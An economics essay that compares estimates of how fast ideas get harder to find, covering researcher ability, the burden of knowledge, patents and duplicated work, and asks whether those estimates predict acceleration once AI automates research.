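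Evidence on prices and productivity fits Kortum's power law better than Jones's thin tail. With a thin tail, the best technique for making a product ends up only slightly better than the second best. Firms' markups, the margins between their prices and costs, should then shrink towards zero, along with differences in productivity. Jones concedes that this doesn't match the facts and that his model needs a separate theory of markups. A power law predicts that markups and productivity differences will last.

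A power law that holds over all of history is also a strong assumption. With a fixed-factor share of 0.3, Kremer's population figures up to 1800 and Philippon's TFP estimates since then imply that technology has risen roughly 55-fold since 10,000 BCE. If k was always 3.1, the chance that a random idea beats the best existing one has fallen about 250,000-fold. Technology also grows about 700 times faster now than then, and population has risen about 1,600-fold. Each person today would therefore have to try, on average, more than 100,000 times as many ideas as a person did in 10,000 BCE.

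Forgetting could explain some of that gap. If people at that time lost 0.02% of their technology each year, the factor falls to about 7,000. Full-time research, writing and better theories might explain the rest. But if they do, then θ rose enormously, and the structure of ideas alone can't explain the history of growth.

The search model doesn't need an exact power law, though, because a wide lognormal distribution looks much like one over a limited range. If the standard deviation of log quality is 2, the local value of k rises by only about 1 over a 55-fold improvement in quality, for example from 2.1 to 3.1. Estimates for the farming era are far too imprecise to rule out a change of that size. So the exponent could be a property of the ideas and still differ between eras.

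These models fit the modern era by construction. Kortum says he needed the power law both to solve the model and to match the trends in patents and productivity, so the match is not evidence for the power law. A better test is to estimate k from other data. Econometric studies generally find that a 1% rise in the stock of past research raises productivity by less than 0.1%, which makes k greater than 10. With k that high, Kortum's model roughly matches the share of resources that goes into research, but industrial research then accounts for only 10–20% of productivity growth. Those studies may miss benefits that spread to other firms and industries, in which case k would be lower. If they don't, most growth comes from something other than measured research, and the 3.1 that economists get by comparing research effort with TFP is not an estimate of the tail.

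## Explanations from institutions and researchers

The modern estimate of 3.1 for β assumes that the efficiency multiplier, θ, has stayed constant since the 1930s. But American research now employs far more people, in larger teams and with much more equipment. If these changes made research less effective, part of the measured β reflects who does research and how they organise it. Another society could then have a lower β while searching for the same ideas.

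The loss of effectiveness would have to be large to matter much. TFP rose 3.3-fold over the period used to estimate the β of 3.1, so halving θ would account for only about 0.6 of that value. Research would have to be about seven times less effective than in the 1930s, for reasons unrelated to the ideas themselves, to lower the modern value to the 1.5 that Roodman's estimate implies for earlier history.

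### Less able researchers

Ekerdt and Wu (2024) argue in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research* that American research grew by recruiting less able people. By their count, the number of researchers rose more than sixfold between 1960 and 2017, and researchers' share of the labour force rose from 0.6% to 1.4%.

This growth would have lowered researchers' average ability only if the new researchers were less able than the existing ones. A brilliant chemist may have gone into management in 1960 because it paid better, and a later boom in research could have brought people like her into the laboratory.

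In Ekerdt and Wu's model, people differ in how much they gain from college, how good they are at research and how good they are at other graduate jobs. They first decide whether to go to college and then whether to become researchers. Ekerdt and Wu infer these abilities from earnings because they can't observe them directly. In surveys from 2010 to 2015, people who left research had been earning about 8% less than those who stayed. People who moved into research from other graduate jobs had been earning about 20% more than the colleagues who stayed in those jobs. The model can match both facts only if the marginal researcher is less able than the average one.

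Ekerdt and Wu use the spread of earnings to estimate how much researchers' average ability has fallen. As colleges admit less able students, graduates' earnings should become more unequal. Between 1960 and 2017, the share of workers with degrees rose from 10% to 37%, and earnings became more unequal among both researchers and other graduates. From this, they estimate that the average ability of researchers fell by 48.9%. Almost all of the fall came from the expansion of college. The share of graduates who went into research shrank, which raised researchers' average ability slightly.

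If R is the number of researchers, a fall in their ability affects idea production through θ. With TFP growth of 1.5% a year, Ekerdt and Wu's calculation gives a β of 1.72 if ability is constant and 0.93 if it fell as they estimate. Selection would then explain about 46% of the decline in research productivity since 1960. However, the 1.72 assumes that the number of researchers grew by 2.6% a year, while a sixfold rise over 57 years is 3.1% a year. At that rate, β would be 2.1 with constant ability and 1.3 with falling ability, and selection would explain a little under 40% of the decline.

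The estimate of 3.1 changes less because its data go back to the 1930s. If ability halved after 1960 and was constant before then, β falls to about 2.5.

Bloom and colleagues tried to allow for falling talent by dividing research spending by graduates' pay. Ekerdt and Wu show why this does not work. Suppose that researchers' average ability halves, and their average pay halves with it. A budget that once paid for 100 researchers now pays for 200 who are half as good, so effective effort is unchanged. But dividing the budget by average pay gives 200, as if effort had doubled. Ekerdt and Wu's estimate implies that average ability fell by about 1.2% a year. If they are right, the rough correction of 1% a year that Bloom and colleagues tried, which also gave a β of 2.5, was about the right size.

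In a later version of the study, Ekerdt and Wu (2026) extend the data to 2021 and put the fall at 52.6%. Their figure for 1970–2021 is 37.6%, or 31.7% if immigrants can differ in ability from people born in the United States. The 31.7% figure is an extreme case because it implies that the average immigrant is better at research than about 95% of people born in the United States.

The weakest point is the assumption that selection caused the entire increase in the spread of graduates' earnings. Computers, for instance, may also have contributed by making the best engineers more valuable. Ekerdt and Wu's sensitivity figures imply that if a tenth of the increase had some other cause, the estimated fall in ability would be about 15% smaller. If half of it did, most of the estimated fall might disappear.

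Other evidence points in the same direction, without settling the size:

- Scientists and engineers in an American survey that began in 1997 had lower and more varied scores on a military aptitude test than those in a survey that began in 1979. Other workers' scores did not change in this way.
- When Denmark expanded its PhD programmes after a policy change in 2002, the average IQ of new PhD students dropped substantially, according to a study that Ekerdt and Wu cite.
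- American inventors who received their first patent in the 2010s earned about 42% fewer citations early in their careers than those who started in the 1980s, after allowing for the year, the technology and the number of co-inventors.

A more extreme claim is that only the best researchers produce ideas that raise productivity. The writer Scott Alexander lists this among possible explanations in a passage that Nintil reproduces. If the best researchers are a fixed fraction of the population, useful effort in the United States has risen only about 2.3-fold since the 1930s, and β is about 1.2. Economists who study early eras also use population as a proxy for effort, so this is arguably the fairest estimate to compare with theirs. But it assumes that moving a larger share of people into research has contributed nothing. Ekerdt and Wu's figures nearly fit that assumption for the years since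 1960. The share of workers in research more than doubled while researchers' average ability halved, so effective effort per worker rose by only about a fifth. Research also expanded before 1960, but their data do not show what happened to ability in those years.

Selection lowers researchers' average ability when research takes a larger *share* of the workforce, whereas the duplication measured by λ gets worse as the *number* of researchers rises. If the share stops rising, average ability stops falling, even if population growth keeps adding researchers. Ekerdt and Wu therefore call this kind of diminishing returns transitional. With population growth of 1% a year, their correction raises the estimate of long-run growth in income per person from 0.58% to 1.08%.

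### More to learn

Later inventors may also produce less because they have more to learn before they can contribute, which the economist Benjamin Jones calls the burden of knowledge. Each inventor starts from nothing and has to understand existing technology before improving on it. As knowledge accumulates, inventors can study for longer, which leaves fewer years for research, or learn a narrower field and rely on colleagues for the rest. Jones therefore predicts that inventors will have their first success at a later age, specialise more and work in larger teams.

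Charles Jones notes that research teams have grown, and Clancy finds that patents have made fewer new connections between technologies since the 1950s. Both would make sense if inventors know less about other fields. But teams may have grown because travel and communication became cheaper, and inventors may have already made the obvious connections.

Longer training can explain only a small part of β unless the lost years are unusually valuable. Suppose that people retire at 65 and now finish their training at 30 instead of 25. They do research for 35 years instead of 40, a loss of 12.5%, which would account for about 0.1 of the 3.1. Larger teams could matter more. If an invention that once took two people now takes three, output per researcher falls by another third, and the two changes together account for about 0.45. These figures are only illustrative, but they suggest that narrow expertise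 would lower output per researcher more than lost time would.

How much research is lost to a late start depends on when people do their best work. *Publish or Perish* (2023), a study of 5.6 million biomedical articles, found that the quality of scientists' research declines steadily over their careers. The decline is easy to miss because abler scientists keep publishing for longer, so older authors are abler on average. If age causes the decline, longer training takes up scientists' best years. But if scientists start with their best ideas and gradually use them up, a late start removes only the weaker years before retirement. The finding also complicates the case for moving grants to younger researchers, who are at their most creative but are less able on average because the weaker ones have not yet left.

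The evidence from collaboration is mixed. In the patent data, adjusting for the number of co-inventors only reduces the decline between generations of inventors from 43% to 42%, so larger teams don't seem to explain it. Ekerdt and Wu accept that a growing burden of knowledge could still explain part of it, for example if inventors now gain less from each year of experience. In *Over a Century of Economics Research Collaboration*, Chen, Qiao and Zhang (2026) examined nearly 500,000 publications and working papers by more than 100,000 economists since 1886. They found that the mix of junior and senior economists in teams had stayed stable. If young economists could no longer reach the frontier without help, one might expect them to work with senior colleagues more often. Economics may not be typical, though, since a young economist needs less equipment and background than a young particle physicist.

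The burden of knowledge is part of β, because it grows with the technology level, A. But it depends on human limits as well as on the ideas. If people lived twice as long or learned twice as fast, the same stock of knowledge would be less of a burden. Better explanations can also reduce the burden. A student today can learn calculus from a textbook in months without reading Newton, so the time needed to reach the frontier does not have to rise in proportion to what people know.

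This is a reason to expect β to differ between eras. A forager could probably learn most of what the band knew while growing up and still have a lifetime to improve on it, so learning a little more would have taken little time away from that work. Once no one could learn everything, each advance left the next generation with less time for research or forced them to specialise. β could therefore have risen over the last few centuries even if ideas themselves had always become harder to find at the same rate.

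### From patents to growth

Researchers could be as productive as ever while the economy gains less from what they find. *Something Is Getting Harder To Find But It's Not Ideas*, a forum post about the Bloom study, compares the economy to a car that burns more and more fuel without accelerating any faster, either because the engine is wasting fuel or because the car is climbing a hill. Lower growth per researcher could likewise come from ideas being harder to find, from lower returns to adding researchers, or from a weaker effect of ideas on output, and data on research and growth alone cannot distinguish these causes.

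Fort and colleagues try to separate them by using patents as a measure of ideas. Their data cover patenting by all American firms over 45 years. They found that patents per unit of research had risen, and that a given percentage increase in a firm's research raises its patenting by at least as much as before. In the 2025 version of the study, they also found little evidence of a general decline in high-quality patenting, which weakens the objection that firms now patent smaller ideas.

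The growth that remains after accounting for patents has fallen, which points to problems outside the laboratory. New techniques may spread more slowly from leading firms to others, regulation may delay their use, or dominant firms may have less reason to adopt them. The magazine Asterisk's *Ideas Aren’t Getting Harder to Find* suggests that ideas may instead have become harder to sell. If so, hiring more researchers would raise growth less than removing the barriers that keep firms from using their ideas, a possibility that EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* also raises.

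National data show how much the choice of measure matters. The table gives average US growth rates for 1968–2019 from *R&D Capital and the Idea Production Function* (Growiec, McAdam and Mućk, 2023).

| Measure | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Researchers | 2.1% |
| Patent applications | 3.2% |
| Patents in force | 2.4% |
| Patent applications per researcher | 1.1% |
| Patent applications per researcher, relative to patents in force | −1.3% |

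If we count patents as ideas, each researcher found more ideas every year but added a smaller percentage to the stock of patents in force, and β is calculated from percentage growth. Measured in patents, β is 1.3 ÷ 2.4, or about 0.5. Philippon's straight line implies that TFP grew by about 1.2% a year over the same period, which gives a β of 1.1 on the TFP scale. Measuring new ideas by the growth of TFP itself, with the same count of researchers, gives a β of 2.8.

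If patents in force were the right measure of technology, most of the measured β for these years would therefore disappear. It would also mean that the growth the economy gets from a given percentage increase in ideas fell 2.7-fold in fifty years, which is a fall in θ in our equation. A fall of that size, applied to the longer period behind the figure of 3.1, would lower β to about 2.3.

A steady link between patents and growth is also compatible with a β above zero. Fort and colleagues found a link between a firm's *growth* in patents and its growth in labour productivity. Suppose that patents rise in proportion to research, and that each extra percentage point of patent growth adds 0.3 percentage points to productivity growth. To keep productivity growing by 1% a year, firms must then increase their patents, and so their research, by 3.3% a year. β is then 3.3, even though patents have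 kept pace with research and their effect on growth has not weakened. The 0.3 is only an example, but Fort and colleagues' results are compatible with a high β.

Growiec and colleagues also think research productivity really has fallen. They prefer patents to TFP as a measure, but concede that firms have become more willing to patent. The average patent may therefore be worth less, or firms may have a growing pool of ideas that they have not yet brought to market. Growiec and colleagues report largely similar results with a count of breakthrough patents and a quality-adjusted version of TFP.

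Computer chips provide a better reply. Nintil found that research effort among chip manufacturers and their suppliers rose eightfold, and adjusting for general inflation instead of wages hardly changes that figure. Weak demand or slow diffusion cannot explain why it took so much more effort to keep transistor counts growing at the same rate, because those counts don't depend on markets or on how fast other firms adopt a technology.

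Changes in markets may even have hidden part of the fall in research productivity. Growiec and colleagues cite an estimate that about half of American TFP growth between 1997 and 2015 came from customers moving to firms with high markups, not from better technology. If so, research produced only about half the growth that economists usually credit to it for those years, and the true β is higher than the measured one.

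### Equipment, rivalry and duplicated work

Growiec and colleagues' explanation is that researchers are short of equipment. They estimated the country's stock of research capital, such as laboratories and computers, and how easily it can replace researchers. When researchers become 1% more expensive relative to equipment, the ratio of equipment to researchers rises by only 0.7–0.8%. Because this increase is less than 1%, the two are complements, so adding researchers does little good if they don't have enough telescopes or computers to use. Once Growiec and colleagues allowed for this, research productivity varied around a constant level.

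This doesn't lower β much, if at all. Research capital grew by 3.4% a year, faster than the number of researchers, so counting it makes total effort grow faster and leaves more of a decline to explain. The claim that equipment was scarce must therefore depend on estimates of how productive the equipment was. They also measure output by the number of patent applications, not the percentage growth of the stock. They accept that exponential growth in ideas has become harder to maintain.

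Rivalry between firms might explain why research benefits them but not the economy. In *The Rising Returns to R&D*, Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025) examine American manufacturers from 1976 to 2018 and find that the effect of research on a firm's TFP and the return on an extra dollar of research both rose sharply. They conclude that innovations must now become obsolete faster, and find direct signs of much stronger technological rivalry.

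Suppose a firm adds one improvement a year. If a tenth of its improvements become obsolete each year, it will eventually have ten in use, but if a fifth do, it will have only five. The firm must then do more research to keep the same number in use, and falling behind is costly, so research is very valuable to it. But when a rival's slightly better product makes the old one worthless, the economy gains only the difference between the two. Rivalry can therefore lower θ even when every researcher finds something new.

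If rivals are working on the same invention, the duplicated effort lowers λ. A lower λ reduces the estimate of β but barely changes the returns to research, r, which are 0.32 when λ is 1, 0.31 when it is 0.75 and 0.28 when it is 0.5. Duplication makes it less likely that research productivity fell because ideas became harder to find, but it does not improve the long-run outlook, whereas an end to a decline in researchers' ability would.

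Some critics blame the way governments and universities run research. Another explanation on Alexander's list is that the academic system has become ten times worse at producing useful research. Even a tenfold fall in θ since the 1930s would leave β at about 1.2, so poor organisation could close the gap with the farming era only if it were extremely poor.

### How far each explanation could lower the modern exponent

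The table applies each explanation separately to the figures behind the estimate of 3.1. It includes better tools, which have the opposite effect from the other explanations. Growiec and colleagues found that researchers' productivity rose by about 1% a year between 1968 and 2019.

| Explanation | Acts through | Assumption | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less able researchers | θ | Average ability has halved since 1960 | 2.5 |
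| More to learn | β, because of human limits | Five more years of training, and teams of three instead of two | 2.7 |
| Less growth from each idea | θ | A 2.7-fold fall since 1968 | 2.3 |
| Duplicated work | λ | λ is 0.75 | 2.4 |
| Scarce equipment | R | Research capital counts as effort | No clear fall |
| Only a fixed elite matters | R | Useful effort grows with population | 1.2 |
| Better tools | θ | Researchers' productivity has risen 1% a year since 1968 | 3.5 |

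If researchers had become less able, had more to learn and produced ideas that brought less growth, and these effects did not overlap, β would be about 1.3. That is slightly below the 1.5 for earlier history, so the apparent difference between the eras would disappear.

Some of these explanations probably overlap. Less able inventors and inventors with more to learn would both produce weaker patents early in their careers, so the decline between generations cannot be attributed in full to both. A larger research workforce is also usually less select, so an economist who ignores ability may blame duplication for the lower output of the extra researchers and estimate a λ that is too low. Rivalry could explain part of the fall in growth from each idea, in which case adding the two would count that part twice.

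The evidence on ability is also in some tension with the evidence on patents. If the ability of researchers fell by 1.2% a year, patents per researcher should have fallen too, but they rose by 1.1% a year. Something else must have raised patents per researcher of a given ability by about 2.3% a year. If firms simply became more willing to patent, patents are a poor measure of ideas, and the case that growth has become harder to find is weaker. If the cause was better tools, they pushed θ up strongly, offsetting the fall in ability, and correcting only for that fall would make β too low.

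## Whether the estimates carry over to AI research

All the estimates of β so far come from research that people did, but AI forecasters want to know what will happen when software does it. Applying the old estimates to AI depends on four premises:

1. The measured β reflects how hard the ideas are to find, not who looked for them.
2. The same β holds in the fields where AI will do research.
3. AI research effort enters the idea production function in the same way as human effort.
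4. No other input, such as computing power, becomes the bottleneck once researchers are plentiful.

Small errors matter here, because estimates of r for AI software are close to 1, the value that separates acceleration from slowdown. Chan and colleagues average earlier results for three subfields of AI research and get a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. Suppose that AI does all the research, and that a developer can run 1% more AI researchers whenever its software becomes 1% more efficient. R is then proportional to A, and the idea production function becomes:

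growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ − β)

With these values, each doubling of efficiency raises the growth rate by 31%, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress becomes ten times as fast within about a year and a half. With a β of 1.5 instead of 1.01, each doubling would lower the growth rate by 7%, so progress would gradually slow. For two of the three subfields, the 90% range for r includes values below 1.

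The λ of 1.40 is odd because it means doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress. If λ is really 1 and r stays the same, the tenfold acceleration takes about 23 months instead of 17.

### What changes when researchers are copies

American research seems to have grown partly by recruiting less able people, which may account for about 0.6 of the β of 3.1. An AI company can instead run more copies of its best model, all equally able, so this cause of falling returns would disappear.

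A fall in average ability may also have distorted the estimates for AI. Tadepalli compares the growth of AI efficiency, about 2.5-fold a year, with the growth of staff at leading AI companies, about 2.4-fold a year. Dividing the logarithm of the first by the logarithm of the second gives an r of 1.07. If, for illustration, the average employee became 10% less able each year during this hiring boom, effective effort grew only 2.1-fold a year and r was about 1.2.

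The years that people spend in training would also mostly stop mattering. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that new copies of a model start with everything the original has learned and can share code and experiment logs without onboarding. The largest training runs can take three months or more, but the developer only has to train the model once for all the copies. Narrow expertise may also be less of a problem. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, suggests that AI could overcome human creative limits by drawing on knowledge from more fields than any individual researcher can master.

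The way companies organise research would change less. Copies of a model will presumably not leave to found a competitor, and Trammell thinks this could help progress a great deal. But rival companies would still keep secrets from each other and work on the same inventions. Slow adoption of new ideas would also still hold back the wider economy, though it matters less inside an AI company, which can use a better algorithm almost at once.

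Duplicated work could be a bigger problem in AI research than in human research, because copies of one model share biases and so tend to make the same mistakes and miss the same ideas. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He expects developers to eventually make AI teams more varied than human ones, but says that AI teams are much less varied today.

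If copying removed the effects of both falling ability and longer training, and these did not overlap, the American β would fall from 3.1 to about 2.1. That would raise r from 0.32 to 0.48, still far too low for acceleration. But the same proportional correction would raise an r of 0.8 to about 1.2, which is high enough. So even if most of the measured β reflects the ideas, the part that reflects people could determine whether AI research accelerates.

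### The mathematical problems solved in 2026

In 2026, people used AI to solve some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Mathematicians had failed to solve these problems for many years, and their knowledge is unlikely to have changed enough shortly before the solutions to explain the timing. So the difficulty of the problems must have depended at least partly on who or what was trying to solve them.

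Mathematics is a good field to look for this effect in, because mathematicians don't have to wait for physical experiments. Benjamin Jones counts pure mathematics among the fields where nearly all the work is thinking and where a superintelligent system could speed up progress enormously.

But a famous proof doesn't show which term of the equation changed. AI could have raised θ, so that every problem takes less work but the harder ones are still just as much harder than the easy ones. Or it could have lowered β, so that the difference between them is smaller. The table shows how many years of work three imaginary problems would take.

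| Problem | Mathematicians | AI, if θ rose 100-fold | AI, if β also fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Harder | 80 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Hardest | 640 | 6.4 | 0.4 |

If AI solves the easiest problem, a rise in θ alone or a fall in β would explain it equally well. The two explanations differ only in how quickly difficulty increases from one problem to the next. If θ alone rose, AI would solve a burst of problems, then slow down as it reached ones that were hard even for it. The burst would last longer if β fell.

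A third possibility is that AI companies put in more effort, which would raise R. To tell these explanations apart, we would need to know how much computing went into each problem, including the failed attempts, and how hard mathematicians thought it was beforehand. The problems AI has solved are probably the ones that suited it best, so they may make the remaining problems look easier than they are. Mathematics has no agreed measure of its technology level either, so any β for it would depend on how we scored a proof.

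### Spillovers between fields

Even if β depended only on the ideas themselves, it might be different in the fields where AI does research. The estimates for chips and software are well below the one for the whole economy. Advances in one field also help research in others, and an estimate for a single field leaves this out.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model research as a network of fields in which progress in one speeds up progress in others. A simple version has only two fields, software (S) and chips (C):

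growth rate of S = θ₁ × S^(−d₁) × C^(s₁)

growth rate of C = θ₂ × C^(−d₂) × S^(s₂)

Here d, the drag within a field, is the percentage by which growth slows when the field advances by 1%, after counting any extra research effort the advance makes possible. If AI does all the research in a field and effort rises in proportion to the field's own technology, d equals β − λ. The spillover, s, is the percentage by which growth in one field speeds up when the other advances by 1%. For example, better chips can run more AI researchers, and better software can help design chips.

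If chips improve by 1%, software can advance by s₁ ÷ d₁ percent before the drag cancels the help. That advance in turn lets chips improve by s₂ ÷ d₂ percent for every 1% of software progress. Growth accelerates if the second improvement in chips is larger than the first, which requires:

s₁ × s₂ > d₁ × d₂

Suppose chips and software both have a drag of 0.3 and spillovers of 0.4. A 1% improvement in chips supports a 1.33% improvement in software, which supports a further 1.78% improvement in chips, and growth accelerates. With spillovers of only 0.2, the same 1% improvement leads to a further improvement in chips of only 0.44%, and growth fades.

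In the first example, software progress on its own would slow down, because a drag of 0.3 means that β is 1.3 if λ is 1, so r is 0.77. Chip progress on its own would slow down too. Together they accelerate, because each provides some of the growth that the other needs, so someone who looked only at software would wrongly predict a slowdown.

Ignoring spillovers can also make AI software look too promising. Growth in computing power may have helped researchers find better algorithms, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the supply of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year. If each 1% of extra computing power speeds up software progress by 0.2%, adding this effect to Tadepalli's figures raises β from 0.93 to 1.19 and lowers r from 1.07 to 0.84. Progress would then slow if AI took over the research but the supply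 of chips stopped growing. Chan and colleagues warn of this bias in existing estimates of r, though nobody knows how large it is.

The network model adds an economic feedback loop, in which AI raises output and some of the extra output pays for more research. In a simulation that Davidson and colleagues calibrated to trends in AI progress, automating all software research and 5% of research in other sectors was enough to send growth to infinity within six years. This suggests that fields with a high β need not prevent an explosion if software helps them enough, but the result depends on the feedback loops staying roughly as strong as assumed.

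Cunningham and colleagues show how feedback loops add up. Suppose the loop from better algorithms to more capable AI and back to better algorithms has a strength of 0.6. In a second loop, with a strength of 0.24, AI earns money that pays for training chips and data. In a third, with a strength of 0.2, the money pays for chips used in research. Each loop is too weak to sustain acceleration alone, but their sum is 1.04, just above the threshold of 1. These strengths are made up, and estimating the real ones would require five quantities that the simpler model does not use. The money can come from a single AI company's revenue, so the loops could matter well before AI has much effect on GDP.

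Rapid progress in AI software also may not spread to the rest of the economy. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which help elsewhere in the economy. AI could become much better at problems where a computer can quickly check the answer, such as making a program run faster, without improving as much at running a hospital or developing a drug. An r above 1 for algorithms would then be a poor guide to returns in those fields.

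### Whether AI effort works like human effort

Cunningham and colleagues combine people, AI researchers and the computing used for experiments into a single measure of research effort so that they can use past data on human researchers. They acknowledge that this assumes all three interact with existing technology in the same way. For example, if AI systems are better than people at building on a large stock of knowledge, their β would be lower than the one estimated from human data.

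Tadepalli objects to treating research effort as one quantity. The standard equation implies that enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. For example, some number of first-year computer science students could together do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible, and the same doubt applies to many mediocre AI systems working together.

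Tadepalli's own model divides research into many tasks, all of which are necessary to some degree. AI can improve by doing its existing tasks with less computing (an efficiency gain) or by learning to do tasks that only people could do before (a capability gain). Neither kind of gain is enough alone. If writing code took a millionth of the computing but people still had to choose every experiment, those choices would hold up the research. With only capability gains, the developer has to spread the same chips over more tasks, and the total amount of AI labour doesn't grow.

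Progress therefore keeps accelerating only if the returns to research exceed 1 for both efficiency and capability. The efficiency returns are the r of 1.07 above, with a 95% range of 0.45 to 2.52. Tadepalli estimates the capability returns from METR's measurements of the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, where length is the time skilled people need for the task. That length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. From the distribution of task lengths, Tadepalli estimates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that still requires people. After allowing for the part of the trend that came from extra computing, Tadepalli puts the capability returns at 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22.

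The returns for efficiency and capability both exceeded 1 in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. This is not the probability of an explosion, because the input ranges were chosen to cover the published evidence. Efficiency had the lower return in 80% of the simulations. Capability looks like less of an obstacle, but its estimate assumes that longer tasks follow the same statistical pattern as the 96 tasks that METR timed. Judging which research question is worth years of work may differ from those tasks in more than length.

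Data on human research can help estimate the model's β and λ, but not how quickly AI will take over the remaining human tasks. In earlier eras, people could do all the tasks in research, so there was no such transition to measure.

### How many researchers can work at once

AI could also increase the number of researchers far beyond anything in the historical data. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing to generate about 10 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, a day. In one set of tests, AI systems used about 500,000 tokens on tasks that would take a person a working day. At that rate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of about 20 million workers. Chan and colleagues allow for an error of a factor of ten either way, and assume that expert-level AI will cost about as much to run as today's systems.

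Leading AI companies now employ thousands of researchers, so two million would be roughly a thousandfold increase. This would make progress a thousand times faster if λ were 1, but only about 32 times faster if λ were 0.5. Both figures assume that λ stays the same throughout the increase, and Trammell argues that it can't.

Trammell gives the example of a factory that makes robots. However many engineers join the factory today, its productivity will not double in ten minutes. The engineers have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, and some of these steps can't start until others have finished. This limits how many engineers can do useful work at any moment. A good simulator could raise the limit by letting them test many changes at once. Trammell calls tools of this kind parallelisation technology.

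In his model, effective research effort is either the effort available or the effort that people know how to use at once, whichever is smaller. The outcome depends on how fast the amount people know how to use grows.

| Growth of the limit on useful effort | What happens once AI does the research |
|---|---|
| At least as fast as research effort | The same as in the standard model |
| Faster than technology, but slower than research effort | Progress still explodes, but more slowly |
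| Only fast enough for ordinary exponential growth | Progress may be faster, but does not keep accelerating |

If, as Trammell thinks, the shortage of researchers was usually the tighter constraint, past data can't show which row applies. Suppose a field can use at most 100,000 researchers. As it grows from 1,000 to 10,000, its growth rate doesn't show where the limit is. An economist could estimate λ and β perfectly from those years and still be wrong about what a million researchers would do.

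The old estimates can still help rule out an explosion from better software alone. Trammell's model, like the standard model, rules one out if AI software has improved more slowly than the effort behind it grew (r below 1). If software has improved faster than effort grew, an explosion is possible, but whether it happens depends on the new limit.

AI research has at least two sources of such a limit. First, training runs and experiments consist partly of calculations that have to wait for earlier ones. Extra chips let a company run more experiments side by side, but they don't shorten these chains of calculations. Second, researchers have to avoid repeating each other's work, learn from each other's results and combine what they find. This should be easier for AI systems than for people, so Trammell expects that the switch to AI could raise the limit sharply, but only once. After that, the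 number of AI researchers might catch up with the limit again.

He proposes an experiment to measure the limit. Researchers would give larger and larger teams of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as making a small language model called NanoGPT train more efficiently, and measure how much progress each team makes in a fixed time. They could see at what team size extra agents start to repeat work or get in each other's way, and whether better coordination tools change that size.

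Starting every team from the same program would separate two effects that historical data mix together. The teams would face the same technology level, so a difference in progress between 10 agents and 1,000 would mostly reflect λ or the limit on useful effort, not β. The test would have to be short, because larger teams might otherwise use up the easy improvements and make β matter again. Letting one team continue for longer would show how quickly ideas become harder to find. Researchers could also check which past improvements to NanoGPT depended on earlier ones, since people could have found the independent ones at the same time.

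Results for a small model might not apply to the largest ones, which take months to train. They would also come from today's agents, whose ideas are too similar. But the experiment would be far more informative than another estimate from data in which the number of researchers rose smoothly.

### Computing power and physical experiments

Research also needs chips, laboratories and materials, and these could hold back progress when researchers are no longer scarce. Benjamin Jones models research as a set of tasks that must all be done on a fixed budget. If AI makes some tasks almost free, the research team can spend the savings on the other tasks, but those tasks still limit the rate of progress.

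How severe the limit is depends on how well more of one task can make up for less of another. In an intermediate case that Jones uses for many of his examples, progress depends on the harmonic mean of the tasks, an average that gives most weight to the lowest values. The formula for unlimited AI is then:

maximum speed-up = 1 ÷ (share of spending on tasks that AI does not improve)²

The table applies it to a field that spends two thirds of its budget on people and one third on machines and other non-labour inputs, which is roughly the split in official figures.

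| Tasks at which AI becomes unlimited | Share of spending on other tasks | Maximum speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the non-labour tasks | 5/6 | 1.44 |
| All of the non-labour tasks | 2/3 | 2.25 |
| All of the non-labour tasks and a quarter of human tasks | 1/2 | 4 |
| All of the non-labour tasks and 90% of human tasks | 1/15 | 225 |

Even infinitely capable AI has modest effects until it does most of the work. Progress can become ten times as fast only if AI does more than about half of the tasks that people now do. Estimates of larger speed-ups also assume that non-labour tasks stop limiting progress, which is unrealistic for a field that relies on particle accelerators or clinical trials.

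Jones bases his use of the harmonic mean partly on an earlier study he co-wrote of hundreds of scientific and technological fields. The median field was close to the harmonic mean, but the study covered combinations of people, not of people and machines. He also points out that economics did not accelerate similarly when computers became vastly better than people at statistical calculations. That is reasonable evidence of bottlenecks, but calculation was one narrow task, and AI may take over many tasks at about the same time.

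These speed-ups are immediate, and β still determines how long they last. If AI made research 225 times as fast, β was 3.1, and nothing else changed, growth would return to its original rate once technology had risen about 5.7-fold. After a 2.25-fold speed-up, growth would return to that rate once technology had risen only 30%.

In AI research, the scarce input could be computing power for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of the computing OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to the final training of its models. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that computing came up as a limiting factor in 11 interviews and data in five. Some interviewees thought engineers could overcome the limits on computing, while others saw physical barriers to explosive growth.

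The rough estimate of r from OpenAI's resources was 0.96, assuming that computing accounts for two thirds of research effort and staff for one third. Suppose that AI researchers replace the staff and the number of chips is fixed. When software becomes 1% more efficient, the company can run 1% more AI researchers, but total research effort rises by only a third of a percent. The effective r is then a third of 0.96, or 0.32, and progress slows quickly.

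But more efficient software may also reduce the compute each experiment needs. If the same chips can run 1% more useful experiments each time software improves by 1%, total effort rises by the full 1% and r is back at 0.96. The dispute is largely about how big experiments need to be. If researchers have to test ideas on models almost as large as their best ones, experiments must grow with the models, and efficiency gains don't let researchers run more of them. Chan and colleagues conclude from the limited data available that software alone could not drive an explosion in that case.

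Researchers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones, and better methods might let them do so more often. But small experiments may reveal little about what works at the largest scale. Cunningham and colleagues say that an attempt to measure how well researchers can substitute for experimental computing was inconclusive. The degree of substitution can change r from about 1 to about a third, so it matters at least as much as the value of β.

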